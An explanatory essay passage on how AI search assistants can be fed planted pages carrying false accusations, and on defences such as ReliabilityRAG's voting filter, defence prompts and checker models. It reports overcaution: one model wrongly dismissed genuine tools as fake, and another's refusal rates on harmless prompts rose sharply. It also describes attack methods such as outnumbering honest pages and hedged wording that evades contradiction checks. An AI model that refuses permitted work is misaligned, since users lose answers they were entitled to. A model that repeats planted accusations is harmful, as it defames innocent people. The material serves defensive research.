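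Even a perfect detector of AI-written text would not show whether a claim is true. Suppose a landlord writes a false accusation without AI, and the tenant asks ChatGPT to help her write a calm denial. A filter that removes AI-written text would keep the accusation and drop the denial. Someone writing in a second language may depend on AI for this kind of help.

A provenance label is a record attached to a text or file that states who or what made it. It can be more reliable than guessing from style, but only if the toolmaker or publisher attaches it. An attacker can use a tool that adds no label, so a missing label proves little. A valid label shows where the text came from but does not show whether it is accurate. Labels can also mislead. The models that Haverals and Martin tested rated text lower when it had an AI label, even when a person had written it.

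Knowing whether several accusations share an origin would be more useful. Chen and colleagues, who ran the SearchGEO test of planted product recommendations, argue that assistants should record where each claim comes from, check whether agreeing sources are independent, and trace citations back to their original source. A system that did this well would count the 21 copies of Aaron Krolik's insult about himself as the handful of posts he submitted. The researchers did not build such a system, and it would struggle with an attacker who rewrites each post and uses a new account every time.

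### Letting the pages vote

Instead of judging each page by itself, an assistant can compare the pages with each other. Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025), in *ReliabilityRAG*, developed a filter that does this in five steps:

1. The search engine returns a ranked list of pages, usually no more than 20. The filter treats a high rank as a sign of reliability.
2. The model answers the question once for each page, using only that page. If the answer is "I don't know", the page drops out.
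3. A smaller model compares every pair of answers. If it puts the probability of a contradiction at 50% or more, the two pages count as contradicting each other.
4. The software finds the largest group of pages in which no two contradict each other. If several groups are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages.
5. The model writes its final answer from that group alone.

Shen and colleagues prove that the filter always selects the honest pages if fewer than half of the remaining pages are planted, the honest pages agree with each other, and the contradiction check never makes a mistake. The filter selects the largest group of pages that don't contradict each other. Every planted page contradicts every honest page, so a group that contains a planted page can't contain any honest ones. The honest pages outnumber the planted ones, so they form the largest group.

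Real contradiction checks make mistakes. A second proof allows for a limited error rate, but only if at most a fifth of the pages are planted. The chance that a planted page gets through then shrinks exponentially as the number of pages grows, so the proof offers little assurance for a search that finds only five. In simulations with an imperfect check, the risk stayed near zero with up to about three planted pages out of 10, or seven out of 20.

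The researchers also tested the filter on real search results. In the most relevant test, the model wrote biographies of 50 people with Wikipedia pages. It received ten search results, one of which the researchers had replaced with false information. GPT-4o then scored each biography from 0 to 100. The table shows the average score without the filter, then with it.

| Model | No false page | False page ranked first | False page ranked last |
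|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 72.9 → 73.5 | 64.1 → 67.2 | 46.1 → 65.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 72.6 → 73.0 | 63.6 → 68.7 | 36.5 → 71.3 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 → 80.1 | 75.2 → 79.3 | 72.9 → 79.9 |

The filter hardly changed the quality of the biographies when there was no false page, and it recovered much of the quality lost when there was one, especially if the false page ranked last. The models tested were small and old, and newer ones may lose less quality even without the filter.

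The filter's main drawback is that it needs an extra model call for each page. On a separate set of questions, it raised Mistral's typical response time with ten pages from 0.17 to 0.61 seconds, a delay few recruiters would notice.

For longer lists, Shen and colleagues draw 20 small samples of two pages each, choosing higher-ranked pages more often, and compare the answers from the samples. If planted pages hold a share η of the total weight, the chance that a sample contains none is:

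Pr[clean sample] = (1 − η)²

When planted pages hold 10% of the weight, 81% of samples are clean on average. The filter takes a majority among the samples, so its guarantee requires more than half of them to be clean, and it fails once planted pages hold about 29% of the weight. A single page can cause trouble if it ranks first. In a test with 50 pages, a malicious page got into the selected group for 61% of questions when it ranked first, but for under 1% when it ranked last.

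Complaint-site posts can reach the first page of search results for a private person's name, so a high rank is poor evidence that a page about that person is reliable.

### When most of the pages are planted

Suppose a recruiter asks an AI assistant whether an applicant left her last job because she stole money. The accusation is false, so every page that makes it is planted. The assistant's search finds five pages, and the contradiction check works perfectly.

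| Pages that accuse her | Pages that say she left for another reason | Pages that don't mention it | What the filter passes to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | The four honest pages |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | The three honest pages |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | The three accusations |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | The one accusation |

With three planted pages, the filter makes the answer worse because it removes the two genuine pages, which contradict the majority. Without the filter, the assistant would at least have read them.

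The last row is probably the most common case for a private person. Her staff page and race results don't include the reason she left her job, so the model answers "I don't know" for each and the safeguard discards those pages. That leaves the accusation as the only answer, although it comes from just one page in five. Keeping the other pages wouldn't help. A race result doesn't contradict an accusation of theft, so all five pages, including the planted one, would reach the model.

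Shen and colleagues assume that planted pages are a small minority, and say that a robust and accurate defence is otherwise impossible. That assumption is reasonable for a question about a head of state. But when only four web pages mention an applicant, an attacker can buy enough posts to outnumber them. One seller charged Liu and colleagues $14 for 13 posts.

Careful wording can also get a planted page past the filter. Shen and colleagues tested a malicious page that told the model to give the true and false answers as alternatives, and the contradiction check rarely flagged it. In the 50-page test, such a page got into the selected group for 72% of questions when it ranked first, compared with 61% for the blunter version. It did no more damage to accuracy, because the model often chose the true answer. A similarly worded accusation, such as "she may have left for a better job, but some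 colleagues suspected theft", could do more harm, because a recruiter may choose someone else on suspicion alone.

### Telling the model to be careful

Companies can also instruct the model to distrust what it reads. In SearchGEO, Chen and colleagues tested a defence prompt that told three models to rank sources in five tiers, check that web addresses were authentic, treat all retrieved text as potentially hostile, and require two or three independent sources before accepting a claim. The researchers also tested the same models inside OpenClaw, the agent software that Shambaugh's attacker used, with its standard instructions and tools. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded.

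| Attack | Model | No defence | Defence prompt | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All attacks | Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| All attacks | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| All attacks | MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |
| Synthetic consensus | Gemini 3 Flash | 72.7% | 54.5% | 63.6% |
| Synthetic consensus | DeepSeek V4 Flash | 34.1% | 13.6% | 22.7% |
| Synthetic consensus | MiniMax M2.7 | 29.5% | 6.8% | 18.2% |

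The prompt costs almost nothing to run and helped all three models, so it seems worth using. But even with the prompt, Gemini 3 Flash still endorsed the attacker's product in more than half of the synthetic consensus cases. That attack supplies three pages that look independent, which is what the prompt tells the model to look for. The prompt didn't help Gemini at all against a chain of planted pages that cite each other.

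OpenClaw's effect depended on the model. It raised the success rate of a single page posing as an authority from 27% to 59% on Gemini but lowered it on the other two models. The researchers did not identify which part of the software was responsible. A company therefore can't assume that a safeguard that works with one model will work with another.

The researchers also had to tell the models in OpenClaw to search. Without that instruction, Gemini searched in only 29% of cases and MiniMax in 0.3%. Not searching prevents an assistant from repeating a planted page, but it also leaves the assistant with nothing useful to tell a recruiter about a private person.

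A model can also be too suspicious. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed a planted product in the main SearchGEO test, even without the defence prompt. Chen and colleagues then asked it to recommend OpenClaw add-ons for ten high-stakes tasks, using only genuine search results. It gave no useful answers, and in eight cases it wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini, which had accepted nearly every invented add-on, gave a useful answer for all ten tasks.

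Claude's false rejections may be a narrow problem. They disappeared in four versions of the tasks where the add-on could only read information, though three of those answers were still unhelpful. Small checks on 11 other tools found no false rejections. But if an assistant made the same mistake when checking people, it might tell a recruiter that an applicant's former employer doesn't seem to exist, just because it was a small firm with one web page.

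### Checking the finished answer

A company could also check an answer before the user sees it. Zhang and colleagues compared each manipulated report with a clean report on the same question. These pairs were more alike than clean reports on different questions about the same topic. The planted recommendation changed only a small part of the text. A false accusation would be just as hard to find this way, because the rest of the applicant's profile could be accurate.

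SearchGEO offers some evidence for using a second model as a checker. Chen and colleagues had models rate the credibility of answers about consumer technology from 0 to 1, without telling them which answers an attack had affected.

| Answers | Rating by the model that wrote them | Rating by a separate checker |
|---|---|---|
| Attack failed | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Attack succeeded | 0.61 | 0.30 |

The separate checker, GPT-5.4-mini, distinguished the two groups much better than the models that had written the answers. Using it requires at least one more model call per answer. But a checker might miss an accusation against an applicant because it can sound like a sober warning, whereas an answer that recommends an unknown product can sound like an advertisement.

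### What should an assistant say about a private person?

None of these safeguards removes every planted accusation, so companies also need a policy for the rest. An assistant can refuse questions about private people, withhold uncorroborated accusations, or report them and describe their source.

The main providers' published commitments are broad. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) commits the company to safeguarding people's privacy in their interactions with AI, and OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls that document the company's formal framework for how models behave. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, describes the values it wants its model to have. Anthropic's rules for users, as reproduced in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*, cover attempts to access private information, such as health data and non-public contact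 details, without permission. A rule against unauthorized access does not settle what an assistant should do with a false accusation that anyone can find in a search.

Refusal is hard to enforce when an agent splits the work into small steps. Chen and colleagues, who built the profiling agent IcebergExplorer, instructed four models to refuse privacy-related tasks. The models refused nothing in 15 of 16 combinations of model and task, and in the other, GPT-4o refused 7% of requests. A step such as extracting facts from a page doesn't look like an invasion of privacy. A recruiter's direct question is easier to recognise as one, and newer models may do better.

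Refusal can also leave other users without answers to reasonable questions. Xu and colleagues measured how often Apertus 1.5 refused prompts from a set that tests for excessive caution. The smaller model's refusal rate rose from 3.6% after the first stage of fine-tuning to 81.5% in the released version, and the larger model's rose from 2.9% to 67.6%. The models should refuse some of those prompts, so only the trend is meaningful. If an assistant refuses a recruiter's question, the recruiter can go back to an ordinary search, where the accusation may appear without a warning.

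Before releasing Apertus 1.5, the team also tested whether it would defame private people in English, German, French, Italian and Serbian in Cyrillic script. The model mostly refused to write false biographies, and it almost always rejected suggestions that someone was involved in an invented lawsuit, except in Serbian. Results also varied with the person's name. The team decided not to delay the release because the model did better than other common open models.

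The report gives no figures for this test, so it's unclear how large the weakness in Serbian is. The health advice test had a similar gap, which suggests the weakness isn't specific to defamation. People who use a less widely spoken language may face this weakness and may also have fewer pages about them in that language.

Withholding uncorroborated accusations is less drastic than refusing to answer, but it also removes true warnings. Suppose an assistant gets 1,000 questions about private individuals and finds an accusation in 100 cases, of which 60 are false and 40 are true. Several pages appear to corroborate 20 of the false accusations, because attackers posted them repeatedly, and 10 of the true ones. Withholding the rest would remove 40 false accusations and 30 true ones.

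| Policy | False accusations passed on | True warnings passed on | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse all questions about private people | 0 | 0 | 0 of 900 |
| Withhold accusations that only one page supports | 20 | 10 | 900 of 900 |
| Report every accusation with its source and standing | 60 | 40 | 900 of 900 |

In an invented example, an assistant finds 100 accusations, 60 of them false, and withholds any that lack a second source. This keeps 40 false accusations from readers, but also 30 true warnings. Two-thirds of the accusations that remain are false, up from 60%, and they look more convincing because several pages seem to agree. The problem is real because an attacker can produce a second source in minutes, while an honest tenant who was alone with a landlord may never find one.

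If an assistant reports an accusation and says how well it is supported (for example, one anonymous post and no court record), readers still see true warnings and have a reason to be cautious about weakly supported claims. But this won't protect an applicant if the recruiter can easily choose someone else.

The best policy probably depends on the question. If a tenant asks whether anyone has complained about a landlord, the assistant should report what it finds and describe the source. If a recruiter asks a general question about an applicant, the assistant should leave out a single anonymous accusation that nobody can check. It would have to do so silently, because mentioning the omission would raise the same suspicion. Some users will object, and users will sometimes miss a warning they needed.

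### A test with invented people

A suitable test of these safeguards would use invented people, so that nobody suffers from the accusations. Researchers would check that each name has no real owner who is easy to find, write three ordinary pages about each person, and add an accusation. Four features of the case would vary:

| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Severity | Rudeness to colleagues, unpaid rent, or fraud |
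| Sources | One report, three copies of one report, or three reports by people who describe separate incidents |
| Author | A person, or a language model given the same facts |
| Rebuttal | None, or a page that denies the accusation and offers evidence |

This gives 36 combinations. With 25 invented people for each, the test would need 900 in total, and each version of each feature would apply to at least 300. That is enough to detect a difference between adoption rates of 20% and 30% about four times out of five. Human writing would be the most expensive part, because people would have to write about 750 of the reports, as well as any rebuttals.

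Software could insert the pages into search results before they reach the model, as in the Cornell Tech experiments, so that nothing goes online. The researchers would ask each assistant a recruiter's neutral question about each person, once with the accusation in the results and once without it. They would also ask for a score, to find out whether an accusation lowers it even when the assistant doesn't repeat the claim. The test would need 1,800 answers per assistant, and another 1,800 for each safeguard. The main SearchGEO experiment had about 4,000 cases, so testing a few models at a time is feasible.

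An assistant should fail the test if it states one anonymous post as fact, or if it leaves out three separate reports of fraud that nobody has rebutted. It should treat three copies of a report as one report, and it shouldn't change its answer just because a model wrote the page. The runs without an accusation would show whether a safeguard makes the assistant refuse harmless questions or doubt honest applicants. Repeating some of the cases in Serbian would show whether the weakness in Apertus 1.5 extends to planted pages.
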